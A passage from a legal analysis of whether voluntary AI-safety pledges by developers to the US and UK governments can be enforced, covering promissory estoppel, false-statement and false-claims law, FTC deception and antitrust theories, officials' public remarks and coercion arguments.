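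The claim becomes weaker still if the decision not to regulate belongs to Congress. Neither the president, who can recommend or veto a bill, nor a committee chair, who has one vote, can testify that Congress would have passed it. To prove causation, the government would have to show that majorities in both houses would have supported a particular text, that the president would have signed it, and that the pledge was the reason none of this happened. Bills also fail because of lobbying, lack of time and disputes over unrelated provisions. The Constitution protects members of Congress from being questioned in court about their legislative acts, so a company could not properly cross-examine them about why they had not passed a bill.

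It would be easier to prove that an agency had decided not to regulate because of a pledge. Suppose an agency already had the power to require safety reports and had published a draft rule, then withdrew it with a written explanation that companies had promised to report voluntarily. That explanation would be a record, made at the time, of the decision, the official who made it, and the reason.

Even then, the government might fail the injustice requirement. The Currys missed a buyout they could not get back, but an agency can normally reissue its rule, and Congress can pass its bill the following year. A judge would probably ask why a government with the power to make law needed a court to enforce a promise. The best answer is that a later law cannot undo some of the harm that may happen in the meantime. The government could also avoid this problem by basing its claim on something it did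 because of the pledge, as Marion County did. If it had hired twenty specialists to review reports that a company promised and never delivered, it could at least prove what it spent on their salaries.

### Other people who might have relied

Section 90 also protects reliance by "a third person", so the claimant doesn't have to be the government that received the pledge. However, not everyone who read the pledge can sue. In the Huntington case, the judge wrote that outsiders who are not intended beneficiaries of a contract can use promissory estoppel only in "the rarest of situations".

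Another signatory could argue that it spent money on safety because it expected its competitors to do the same. But according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article that is very critical of the accord, every signatory already had the controls the accord describes. If so, signing changed little of what the companies did, and a signatory would struggle to show that it had relied on the others' pledges.

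A company that delayed a profitable model because a rival had promised to delay too would have a clearer loss, but in suing it would also be describing an agreement between competitors. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) that antitrust authorities could treat coordinated commitments to slow AI development as agreements to restrict output or innovation. Courts generally refuse to enforce promises that break antitrust law, so the company might harm itself by suing. An agreement to hire auditors carries less antitrust risk because it need not affect how much anyone produces.

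Employees have an advantage because they can often point to something definite they gave up. A safety researcher might leave a secure university post because a developer promised to stop work on any model it could not make safe. If the developer dropped the promise a month later, the researcher could cite the pharmacist's case in *Grouse* and seek lost wages. The claim would be much stronger if a manager had made the promise to the researcher during recruitment, since few people would believe that a pledge from a summit in Seoul had led someone to change careers.

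Past cases about factories are discouraging for employees. In *Local 1330 v. United States Steel*, which a federal appeal court decided in 1980, the company had used recorded messages on a telephone hotline to tell workers in Youngstown, Ohio, that their plants would stay open if they became profitable. It later told them that the plants had become profitable, but closed them anyway. The workers lost, mainly because the court accepted the company's way of calculating profit, under which the plants were still losing money. AI companies would have similar room to argue if their pledges depended on risk thresholds that they defined and measured themselves.

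Outside researchers could have a claim if they spent money preparing to use something a company had promised. For example, a university laboratory might build software to compare the safety reports that companies committed in 2023 to publish. If one company stopped publishing them, the laboratory could prove what it had spent, but it would also have to persuade a court that the company should have foreseen this use and that fairness required compensation.

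A user who bought a model because of a pledge would usually do better under consumer-protection law, which does not require proof of a clear promise. A business customer would probably have a written contract. If the contract excluded earlier assurances, as many do, a court would be unlikely to find that the customer had reasonably relied on a pledge to the White House.

### The English rule

English law is much less favourable to a claimant. In *Combe v Combe* (1951), a husband promised his wife £100 a year and did not pay. She sued, and the Court of Appeal rejected her claim because she had given no consideration and promissory estoppel could not take its place. Lord Justice Denning, who had revived the doctrine a few years earlier, said that it "does not create new causes of action". Lord Justice Birkett agreed with the husband's lawyer that it was a shield and not a sword. LawTeacher's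 *Combe v Combe*, updated in March 2026, describes the decision as still the leading authority.

The wife's position resembles that of a government that decides not to regulate. She had not applied to a court for maintenance, and she could argue that she had held back because of her husband's promise. The court did not accept this as consideration because he had never asked her to hold back. In the text of the Seoul commitments, the companies did not ask Britain to postpone legislation either, so the British government would face the same problem if it claimed to have postponed legislation in return for their promises.

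An English court applying English law would therefore not let the British government use promissory estoppel to sue a company over the Seoul commitments. A related English doctrine, proprietary estoppel, can support a claim, but it concerns rights in property such as land. California allows claims based on promissory estoppel, so the government might argue that Californian law governs a pledge by OpenAI or Anthropic. It would still have to prove that it had reasonably relied on a text that calls the commitments voluntary.

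A company could use the English doctrine more easily than the government could. The Gazette explains in *What you need to know about promissory estoppel* that it works as a defence when the parties already have a legal relationship. Suppose a company had a contract to give British officials access to its models by 1 March, and the officials assured it that they would not insist on the date. If the company rearranged its work as a result, the assurance might give it a defence if the government sued over the delay.

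### A claim over outside audits

These invented facts, which favour the government, show how an American claim based on the accord's clause on outside audits might go. Congress has given an agency the power to require audits of advanced AI models, and the agency has drafted a rule. In October 2026 it withdraws the draft, publicly explaining that six leading companies have just committed to outside audits. Two years later, one of the six has not hired an auditor. One of its models breaks into a federal computer network, and the government spends $5 million on repairs. The government sues for the money and for an order that the company hire an auditor.

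The company would first deny making a definite promise, citing the words "believe" and "should" and the lack of a deadline or testing method. The government would cite the accord's firmer statement that the companies "are committed to doing this". I think the government has the better argument on these facts, because vague wording is a poor excuse for hiring no auditor in two years. The vagueness would matter if the company had hired a weak one.

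The government would be strongest on foreseeability and actual reliance. The signatories raised the possibility of future regulation in the accord, so they could foresee that an agency might hold off on regulating. The withdrawal notice records that this agency did. The company could respond that the White House would have blocked the rule anyway, but it would need evidence, such as a memo from before the companies signed that ordered the agency to drop the draft.

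Its best defence would be that the agency's reliance was unreasonable. The president had called the accord voluntary and only morally binding, and the agency's lawyers must have known that a rule would have been enforceable. The government could reply that the signatories promised to carry out the audits "regardless of whether this is required", which sounds like an assurance that no rule was necessary. Still, after Ypsilanti, a judge would probably expect an agency that wanted a firm commitment to ask for one.

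The government would also have trouble showing that only enforcement could avoid injustice. It would probably not get the order, because the agency could reissue its rule and require audits of every company. The $5 million is a better basis for a claim, since a new rule would not repay it. But the government would have to prove that an audit would probably have caught the problem, and the judge might decide that the government should seek the cost of the break-in under the ordinary law on negligence or computer intrusion.

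The agency could have avoided much of this difficulty if, before withdrawing the draft, it had got the company to agree in writing to hire an auditor by a certain date in return for the withdrawal. But then each side would have given something to the other, and if the agency had the authority to make such a deal, the government could sue for breach of contract and would not need promissory estoppel.

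## Is it unlawful to mislead a government about safety plans?

Several laws punish a company for misleading officials, and unlike claims in contract or promissory estoppel, they don't require the government to show that the company owed it anything. They protect the government's own decisions, so they apply because the company was addressing officials, the same fact that makes consumer deception hard to prove. Nobody appears to have used any of them over an AI pledge. A case could exist without the public knowing, because grand juries meet in secret and whistleblowers' suits under the False Claims Act start out under seal.

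### The false-statements statute

The general federal law on lying to the government is section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which covers anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of any of the three branches. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that the speaker need not be under oath, that the usual maximum sentence is five years, and that courts have convicted corporations as well as individuals. Prosecutors use the law regularly. TRAC's enforcement statistics page, *Statements or entries generally*, counts 218 prosecutions in fiscal year 2026 as of March.

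A statement is material if it could naturally influence the officials to whom it is made. The prosecutor does not have to show that it did, and a lie can be material even if the officials knew it was false. A prosecutor therefore avoids the causation problem that weakens a promissory estoppel claim. If a company lied about its plans for outside testing while the White House was considering whether to require such testing, the lie could be material even if the president had already made up his mind.

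The speaker's state of mind is harder to prove. The speaker must have known that the statement was false, or deliberately avoided finding out, and must have meant to deceive. "Willfully" also means that the speaker knew the conduct was unlawful. An executive might claim to have thought that a voluntary pledge had no legal force, but they could have thought that and still known that it was unlawful to lie to the president about the company's plans. A better defence would be that the speaker did not know the statement was false. For example, a chief executive at the ceremony may have believed that the company would hire outside testers, unaware that a finance manager had already cut the budget for them.

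### When a promise is a false statement

Most of the AI pledges concern future conduct, so a company could argue that they were neither true nor false when it made them. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this kind of argument from a seller of steam irons in *United States v. Nitin Shah* (1995).

In June 1992 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys supplies for federal agencies, asked for bids on irons and ironing boards. On 7 July Nitin Shah, who ran Omega Electronics, telephoned a competitor, Jerome Kipper, and proposed that they exchange prices and split the work. Kipper was noncommittal. The next day Shah signed a bid form certifying that his prices "have not been and will not be" disclosed to a competitor before the award. Kipper reported him and called him back on 15 July under a GSA investigator's supervision. Shah then faxed his prices, and Kipper sent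 made-up figures in return. A jury convicted Shah, and the trial court sentenced him to three years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

Shah had not disclosed any prices when he signed the form, so only the words "will not be" could have been false. He argued that they were just a prediction. Judge Garwood, who wrote the appeal court's opinion, agreed that breaking a promise isn't enough for a conviction, since otherwise every breach of a government contract could be a crime. But he held that people who promise to do something normally also represent that they intend to do it. He pointed out that "I will not disclose prices, but I intend to disclose prices" is nonsense. If people don't intend to keep a promise when they make it, that representation is false.

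Under section 1001, then, a pledge can be a false statement if the company never meant to keep it, but not if the company made it sincerely and later abandoned it. The company's original intention can be hard to prove even with good evidence, as it can under deception law. Garwood called the case against Shah "a close one", although Shah had proposed the exchange the day before he signed the form and went through with it a week later. He noted that a jury may sometimes infer bad faith if someone breaks a promise soon after making it and nothing has changed.

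If a company signed the 2026 accord on 29 September and rejected every possible auditor in October, with no change in its finances or its models, a jury might infer that it had never meant to hire one. If new managers cancelled the audits in 2028 to save money, that would be very weak evidence of what the company intended in 2026.

Garwood also required the circumstances to show "plainly, albeit implicitly" that the speaker was claiming an intention to perform. The White House commitment to publish reports would probably meet this test. A company that promises to "work toward" sharing information implies only that it intends to make some effort. The clause on how long the commitments last uses the verb "intend", so it describes the companies' state of mind directly and does not need to imply it. The court treated state of mind as a fact that someone can misrepresent.

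### A matter within federal jurisdiction

When Shah signed his form, section 1001 covered matters within the jurisdiction of a "department or agency". It now refers to the executive branch, which clearly includes the White House. It is less certain whether a public pledge is a "matter within the jurisdiction" of that branch.

The Supreme Court interpreted those words broadly in *United States v. Rodgers* (1984). The defendant had falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped, and later told the Secret Service that she was plotting to kill the president. The Court held that jurisdiction covers everything entrusted to an agency's authority, including investigations, but not matters peripheral to its business. So prosecutors would not have to show that the White House had the power to approve or ban AI models. The Justice Department has also read the words broadly. Under *Jurisdictional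 Requirements Satisfied*, part of an archived department manual, it is enough that the speaker's act "was calculated to induce government action". A company that made a pledge to head off regulation could reply that it was trying to induce inaction, but choosing not to regulate is also a government decision.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has a narrower test. In *United States v. Holstrom*, a case about allegedly false time cards, it repeated that a false statement must be "directly related to an authorized function" of the agency.

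Under either test, much would depend on how officials were using the pledge. In July 2023 the White House was already preparing its executive order on safety-test reports, which relied on the Defense Production Act. The White House commitments on testing were closely related to that work, so a court could well find that they met the requirement. The 2026 accord is more doubtful because the White House announced no rule, review or other official decision that depended on it. A false answer to CAISI, the government institute that tests frontier models, would be a much easier case than a false sentence in the accord.

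Section 1001 covers Congress more narrowly. According to the Congressional Research Service, it applies to administrative matters, such as procurement, and to investigations and reviews conducted under the authority of a committee or another congressional body. An executive could be liable for repeating an insincere pledge to an investigating committee, but probably not for repeating it to a senator in casual conversation.

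The statute protects only the American government, so it would not normally cover a lie a company told the British and South Korean governments in the Seoul commitments. English law has no equally general crime of lying to officials. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a false statement about one's own intentions can be fraud, but only if the speaker is dishonest and means to gain money or property or to cause someone else a loss. Fraud would be easier to prove against a company that lied to win a British government contract than against one that lied to look responsible at a summit.

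### Misleading a regulator to control a market

Section 5 forbids unfair methods of competition as well as deceptive practices. The FTC has used the competition provision against a company it accused of misleading a state regulator, and its case did not depend on whether any consumer had heard the company's statements.

The company was the Union Oil Company of California (Unocal). In 1991 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) was writing standards for cleaner gasoline. According to the FTC's allegations, which its chairman, Muris, recounts in *In the Matter of Union Oil Company of California* (2004), Unocal gave CARB research on how the make-up of gasoline affects emissions. That August it wrote that the data were "non-proprietary" and available to the public. It did not mention that it had applied for a patent based on the research eight months earlier.

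In November 1991 CARB set limits on eight properties of gasoline, five of which also appeared in Unocal's patent claims. Refiners spent billions of dollars adapting their plants. Unocal announced its patent in January 1995, and a jury later ordered refiners to pay it 5.75 cents per gallon of infringing gasoline.

The FTC charged Unocal with monopolisation in 2003. An administrative law judge dismissed the case, largely on the ground that companies are free to lobby, but the FTC voted 5–0 in July 2004 to reinstate it. A trial ended in January 2005. Before the judge ruled, Unocal and its buyer, Chevron, agreed to stop enforcing the patents, which the FTC estimated could have cost Californians more than $500 million a year. The FTC said in its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* that the settlement gave it all the relief it had sought. Unocal did not admit breaking the law, and no judge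 decided whether it had misled CARB.

### Does the right to petition protect a false pledge?

Unocal's main defence was the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s. In the first, railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would hurt their competitors, the truckers. The railroads' publicists had made their own material look like the views of independent groups. The Court still held that antitrust law does not apply to attempts to influence legislation, partly because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. It later extended the protection to people who petition the executive branch, agencies and courts. The protection does not cover a "sham", such as a baseless lawsuit brought only to burden a competitor.

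Muris held that the doctrine does not protect every lie. The Supreme Court had remarked that misrepresentations "condoned in the political arena" are not immune in court-like proceedings, though Muris acknowledged that the Court had left the law unsettled. Many federal appeals courts had already refused to protect some lies to agencies. He noted that the Constitution does not protect deliberate falsehoods, even in a petition to the president. He also reasoned that when an agency acts on a company's false information, the company is partly making the decision.

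Muris then considered whether CARB's work was political. He looked at four features of the proceeding because he thought the administrative law judge's view, that writing general rules resembles legislation, was too simple. The table applies these features to CARB, as the FTC described it, and to a pledge made at the White House.

| Feature | CARB's gasoline rules | A pledge at the White House |
|---|---|---|
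| Officials expect the truth | CARB relied on technical data from industry | Officials expect some political exaggeration, but less about technical facts |
| Officials have limited discretion | A statute set the goals, and courts could check the evidence | The president can support or oppose regulation for almost any reason |
| Officials must rely on the company | Only Unocal knew whether it would enforce its patents | Often only the company knows what tests it plans |
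| Someone can trace the decision to the statement | CARB gave written reasons and cited Unocal's study | Officials rarely explain why they did not regulate |

Muris also required the misrepresentation to be deliberate, factually verifiable and central to the decision. A false promise to hire outside testers might meet the first two conditions, but it would be very hard to show that it was central to a president's decision not to regulate. The doctrine would therefore probably protect a company against an antitrust claim over a pledge it made to influence national policy. The claimant would also have to show that the pledge harmed competition, and a company does not usually gain control of a market by exaggerating its safety plans.

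The result could be different if an agency were writing detailed rules. Suppose a developer told the agency that its method of watermarking AI-generated images was free for anyone to use. The agency then required every company to use it, and the developer demanded royalties under a patent it had not mentioned. This would be very similar to what the FTC accused Unocal of doing.

Noerr-Pennington would be a poor defence to a charge under section 1001, because the prosecutor has to prove a knowing lie. It would also be weak if a company repeated a pledge when marketing its products to customers. Muris considered Unocal's statements to private industry groups separately and refused to treat them as protected lobbying if they had directly influenced refiners' investments.

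### Selling AI to the government

The False Claims Act applies when someone seeks money from the federal government. (The Shah opinion also calls section 1001 by this name.) A company is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment, or knowingly uses a material false statement to get one paid. It must generally pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge, and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove specific intent to defraud. Private people can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers, so a safety researcher who knew that a company had faked its tests would have a strong incentive to come forward.

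A White House pledge could become relevant if the company repeated it to win or keep a government contract, although the pledge itself is not a claim for payment. Suppose a developer's bid to run a chatbot for the Department of Veterans Affairs stated that outside experts test all its models before release, and the department chose it partly for that reason. If the developer knew no such tests took place, every invoice could be a false claim. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess* (1943), where electrical contractors around Pittsburgh rigged bids for federally funded projects. It held that the fraud tainted every payment they received.

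The false statement must also have been material, meaning that it mattered to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a clinic had billed a public health programme for treatment by staff who lacked the required qualifications. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be false because of what it leaves out, but called the materiality test "demanding". If officials know that a supplier has broken a requirement and still pay in full, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency would therefore have a weak case if it renewed a developer's contract after learning that the developer had skipped its promised tests.

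A developer might also make an honest promise in its bid and stop the tests a year later. The bid would not have been false, but the developer could still be liable if, to get paid, it then certified that it was meeting every term of the contract. A criminal law also covers false claims. Wigley, Benson and Lincoln (2023) explain in *False Statements and False Claims* that some appeals courts require only that the defendant acted knowingly under it, whereas section 1001 also requires wilfulness.

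### What a duty of accuracy adds

Violating these American laws requires at least recklessness, and usually a deliberate lie. A case is much easier when companies have a specific legal duty to give officials accurate information, as they do under European merger law.

When Facebook sought approval to buy WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) reports that the matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this. The Commission fined Facebook for two infringements, giving misleading information in the form it filed and again in its reply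 to a request for information.

The Commission only had to show that Facebook had been negligent, not that it had lied, and Facebook admitted negligence, according to the European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*. The Commission also did not have to show that the information had affected its decision. It said the information had not, because it had also assessed the merger on the assumption that matching was possible. Under the test in Unocal, an antitrust case would probably have failed if Facebook had only been negligent or if the information had not affected the decision.

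In 2004, the EU also raised the maximum fine from €50,000 to 1% of a company's global revenue, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Fines Facebook €110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017).

None of the AI pledges came with a similar duty. If a developer carelessly told the White House that outsiders had tested all its models when they had tested all but one, section 1001 would not apply because nobody had lied. Under a rule like the European one, the same mistake could lead to a large fine. But even that duty would not require a developer to keep its promises. If Facebook had truthfully said in 2014 that it had no plans to match accounts, then decided in 2016 to match them, the Commission would have had much less reason to fine it for giving misleading information.

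## What have officials said about holding companies to their pledges, and does it matter?

Officials have described the AI pledges as everything from enforceable to a matter of honour, sometimes in the same interview. An official can't create a legal duty just by announcing one, so these remarks don't settle what a company is legally required to do. But they can be evidence of what the government and the companies meant, and statements by the FTC's leaders affect whether anyone will bring a case.

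### Washington in 2023

The White House briefed reporters on 20 July 2023, the day before the ceremony. According to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*, an official said companies outside the first seven "have an obligation to live up to the standards" of safety, security and trust, then said they "may choose" to join. Since companies could choose whether to accept this obligation, it sounds like a moral one.

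Jeff Zients, President Biden's chief of staff, went further, telling NPR that the administration would "use every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, but he immediately added that it needed legislation. In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority*, he said the government needed a law "to have the regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable". His first remark seemed to assume the administration already had the power he was asking Congress for, unless by "every lever" he meant existing laws such as Section 5, which would cover only some breaches.

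Biden said at the ceremony on 21 July that the commitments "are real, and they are concrete", a remark Furchtgott-Roth and Arner quote with some scepticism. He also said managing the risks of AI would "require some new laws, regulations and oversight", according to The Washington Times (2023).

An FTC official who would not be named came closest to offering a legal theory. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner report that the official told The Washington Post only that departures from the commitments might be deceptive practices under Section 5. The official could not commit the agency, because the FTC brings a case only when its commissioners vote for one. The Post also pointed out that the pledge used broad language and had no deadlines or reporting requirements, which could make it hard for regulators to hold companies to their promises.

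Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, spoke at an advertising conference in September 2023, a week after the second group of companies joined. In his speech, *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation* (Levine, 2023), he said self-regulation can succeed if it has clear objectives and an independent body to make and enforce the rules. He thought the most important condition was a clear legal framework with an outside enforcer, such as the FTC, "able to act as a cop on the beat".

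Levine's evidence came from online privacy. In 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a privacy law, and companies stepped up their efforts to regulate themselves. The agency dropped the request less than 18 months later, and those efforts collapsed. It asked again in 2012, but Congress had still not passed a general privacy law when Levine spoke. He called the decision to rely on self-regulation a grave mistake.

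The speech does not show that the FTC would enforce the White House commitments. Levine did not mention them, and he said that his views were his own. The commitments would also do badly on his test. He listed "how to report on vulnerabilities and limitations" among the AI questions on which nobody agreed what the objective should be, and seven companies had promised the White House reports on much the same subject two months earlier.

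### London and the Seoul commitments

British ministers made no comparable threat to enforce the Seoul commitments. When the government announced them on 21 May 2024, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said companies would "provide transparency and accountability on their plans to develop safe AI", but he did not mention a penalty. Three months earlier, his technology department had written that AI would eventually require legislation in every country, once governments understood the risks better.

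The Labour Party won power that July after promising "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech, the new government said more cautiously that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill would make companies' voluntary AI testing agreements with the government legally binding. He expected to legislate within about a year.

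The government did not introduce the bill on that timetable. In mid-2025 ministers were talking about a broader bill in a later session of Parliament, but they had not introduced one by the end of that year. Meanwhile, Kyle signed the non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Kyle's promise of a law to make voluntary agreements binding is probably the most useful British statement for a company's lawyers, because it implies that he thinks the agreements aren't binding yet. He was talking about agreements on testing, though, and did not single out the Seoul commitments.

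### The Trump administration and the 2026 accord

On 25 September, a few days before the 2026 accord, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told a conference in Austin that developers, not their AI agents, should be liable for harm the agents cause, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct*. He wanted the government to use the legal tools it already had. For example, he suggested that the FTC's authority to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers.

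He was also suspicious of the companies' motives. Some had asked simultaneously for safety regulation and for antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limits on AI development. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted their sincerity, and Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026) quotes his remark about them in its title.

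On 29 September, President Trump called the accord "morally binding". He added that the companies were "going to police themselves", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). The vice president told the same gathering that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Zients had spoken of using levers for enforcement in 2023, but nobody from the administration did so for this accord.

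The FTC then did more than it had under Biden, whose language was stronger. News of its investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others broke the next day. On 14 October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each is more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC is asking for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and details of privacy policies. It also plans to make senior executives testify.

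No current FTC commissioner appears to have said publicly whether breaking the accord would violate Section 5. Ferguson and Trump have both stressed that the government will enforce existing laws against bad conduct, as Baker Botts notes, but that would be true even if nobody had signed anything. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, dismissed the accord on television on 4 October, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and asking Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She did not point to the FTC's own powers, although she led the agency when the unnamed official spoke to the Post.

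### What the remarks do in law

The FTC gets its powers from statutes, and a White House chief of staff cannot add to them. One of the tools Zients had in mind was also weaker than it used to be. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of getting money back for deceived consumers directly through the courts, and Levine complained in his speech that this had made its work much harder.

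The same limit applies to firmer announcements. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Ferguson helps lead, responded to an incident involving Anthropic by announcing what Curi calls an "industry-wide mandate" to report and fix such incidents immediately. Companies may well comply, but a task force can require this only if a statute or contract lets the government demand it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the group's job as coordinating federal policy and writing a report within 120 days, which does not seem to include the power to make rules.

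Officials' statements also do not bind their successors. If an FTC chair announced that every broken pledge was deceptive, the next chair could disagree, and a court would decide for itself what Section 5 means. The rule also protects the government. A company could not argue in its defense that the president had left it to police itself, just as the farmers in *Merrill* could not rely on the agent's word.

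A president's view carries more weight inside the government. A February 2025 executive order bars federal employees, including those at independent agencies such as the FTC, from presenting a legal interpretation as government policy if it contradicts the president's, unless they have permission. FTC lawyers who wanted to argue that the accord was a contract might have to explain why the president had called it only morally binding. But a casual remark to reporters is probably not the kind of legal opinion the order covers. Lawyers bringing a deception case could also avoid the conflict by not raising the accord's legal status.

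Officials' remarks are more useful as evidence of what the parties intended, which matters to a contract claim. They could support either side. A lawyer for the government would quote Biden's "real" and "concrete" and Zients's "enforce", while the company's lawyer would quote both men's calls for legislation and Trump's "morally binding".

The company has the stronger argument here, because remarks made in front of both sides count for more than an interview with one. Biden asked for new laws as he presented the companies' commitments to the public. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told Axios that government would have to do a lot more and that he thought "the companies recognize that, too". In 2026 Elon Musk described the accord as companies "grading each other's homework", according to Hürriyet Daily News. That arrangement leaves no obvious role for a court. Dario Amodei of Anthropic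 said after the same meeting that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion".

A public warning can also make it harder for a company to claim surprise. The hotel chain Wyndham argued that the FTC had never given it fair notice of what Section 5 required on cybersecurity. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2015, partly because the agency had already published a guide and a series of complaints about similar failures. An anonymous remark in a newspaper is much weaker notice than those official publications. But a company that had read the Post, and the law firms' warnings that followed, would struggle to say that a deception case over its White House commitments was unexpected.

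Officials' statements might also influence what consumers believe. Consumers could reasonably expect companies to keep the commitments if they heard the president call them concrete, but might expect less if they heard that companies would police themselves. The FTC would still have to base its case on what the company said, which would include the president's praise if the company quoted it on its own website.

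### Did the companies really volunteer?

If the government tried to enforce a pledge, the company could claim that it had signed under threat. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner believe the White House commitments were "anything but voluntary". They argue that businesses make agreements every day without travelling to the White House, and that officials planned and coordinated the event. They add that the administration may have offered concessions to companies that signed and threatened those that would not.

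The constitutional version of this argument starts from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban or seize anything, but it told distributors by letter which titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. It also sent its lists to the police, and an officer would visit to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor, Max Silverstein, stopped selling the listed books and returned his unsold copies. The Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that he had been free to ignore the letters. It held that this was informal censorship and that his compliance was not voluntary, because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats".

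The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurers in New York. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that after a school shooting in 2018 she told executives from the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing their breaches of insurance law if they stopped doing business with gun groups. She later wrote to insurers and banks, urging them to reconsider their ties with the NRA. The Court unanimously held that, if these allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment by using her power over insurers to punish the NRA's advocacy. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the Court, considered factors such as the official's authority, the wording of the message, and whether its audience took it as a threat.

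An AI company could point to some facts that fit these cases. When the seven companies came to the White House in July 2023, the administration was already planning to regulate, and news had broken about a week earlier that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. A company under investigation might feel, as Lloyd's allegedly did, that cooperating would be wise.

But nobody has produced evidence that an official linked the two. Vullo allegedly offered leniency in exchange for a specific act, whereas Furchtgott-Roth and Arner only infer that there may have been threats. The 2026 accord fits their theory even less well. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and the government has announced no punishment. Two companies that did sign received subpoenas two weeks later, so signing evidently didn't protect them from the FTC.

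The subject of the pledges also weakens the objection. In both cases officials were trying to suppress books or opinions. A promise to secure model weights against hackers has little to do with anyone's opinions, and the government can generally require safety tests of a product without raising a First Amendment issue. The objection has more force for promises to publish reports or label AI-generated images, because the Constitution also limits the government's power to make people speak. A company can give up a constitutional right only voluntarily, so a court would have to take evidence of threats seriously if the government asked it to order a company to publish.

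The usual reply is that persuasion is lawful. Sotomayor wrote that officials may share their views freely and criticise others forcefully, and that Vullo could have condemned the NRA as much as she liked. A president who tells an industry that he will ask Congress for a law unless it behaves better is saying how he will use a power he has. Similarly, in ordinary contract law, a threat to do something lawful does not usually count as duress.

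The steel case would, however, be a problem for a government that enforced the pledge, because Judge McGowan upheld that arrangement largely because the executive could not penalise the producers. If an administration persuaded companies to accept voluntary standards and then punished them for falling short, it could not rely on that reasoning, and a company could argue that the president had made law without Congress. Tougher statements from officials about enforcement would strengthen the company's argument.

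A deception case largely avoids the problem, because it concerns what the company told consumers. Even a company that joined the president reluctantly would have no excuse for falsely telling customers on its sales page that it had run tests, since nobody forced it to advertise them.

### How the FTC's policy has changed

Since 2025, the FTC's willingness to bring an AI case has depended heavily on the legal theory behind it. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the agency to review investigations begun under Biden to ensure that they "do not advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the agency to review final orders and settlements and, where appropriate, try to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. DiResta (2026) quotes the instruction and traces what followed in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to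 AI Regulation*.

The main order affected was against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce customer reviews, among other things. The FTC under Khan had alleged that Rytr gave users the means to deceive people with fake reviews, and that it was unfair to offer a service that could generate so many reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr agreed to stop offering review generation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, finding that the original complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5 because it did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive material itself or had reason to know that users would. The FTC relied on Ferguson's earlier dissent, in which he objected to treating an AI tool as illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud".

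The decision matters to safety pledges partly because it shows that a settlement may not last. Google's privacy order was to run for 20 years, but new commissioners cancelled Rytr's after about a year. An AI company that settled a case over a broken pledge could ask a friendlier commission to cancel its order too.

The FTC has meanwhile continued to bring cases about false claims, which DiResta calls a "dual approach". In one case, a media company and two marketing firms sold an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to target advertisements based on conversations near people's devices. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to conversations and that the firms were reselling email lists bought from data brokers. The media company agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each. In another, the makers of Air AI accepted a proposed order with an $18 million judgment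 over allegations that they made unsupported claims about its performance and how much buyers would earn with it.

The FTC's order against Workado is the best guide to a case about safety tests. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed to have developed it using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the model mainly on academic writing and so had no adequate basis for claiming it was accurate on ordinary text. A developer would make much the same mistake if it claimed that outsiders had thoroughly tested whether its model could help someone build biological weapons, when they had tested only its coding ability.

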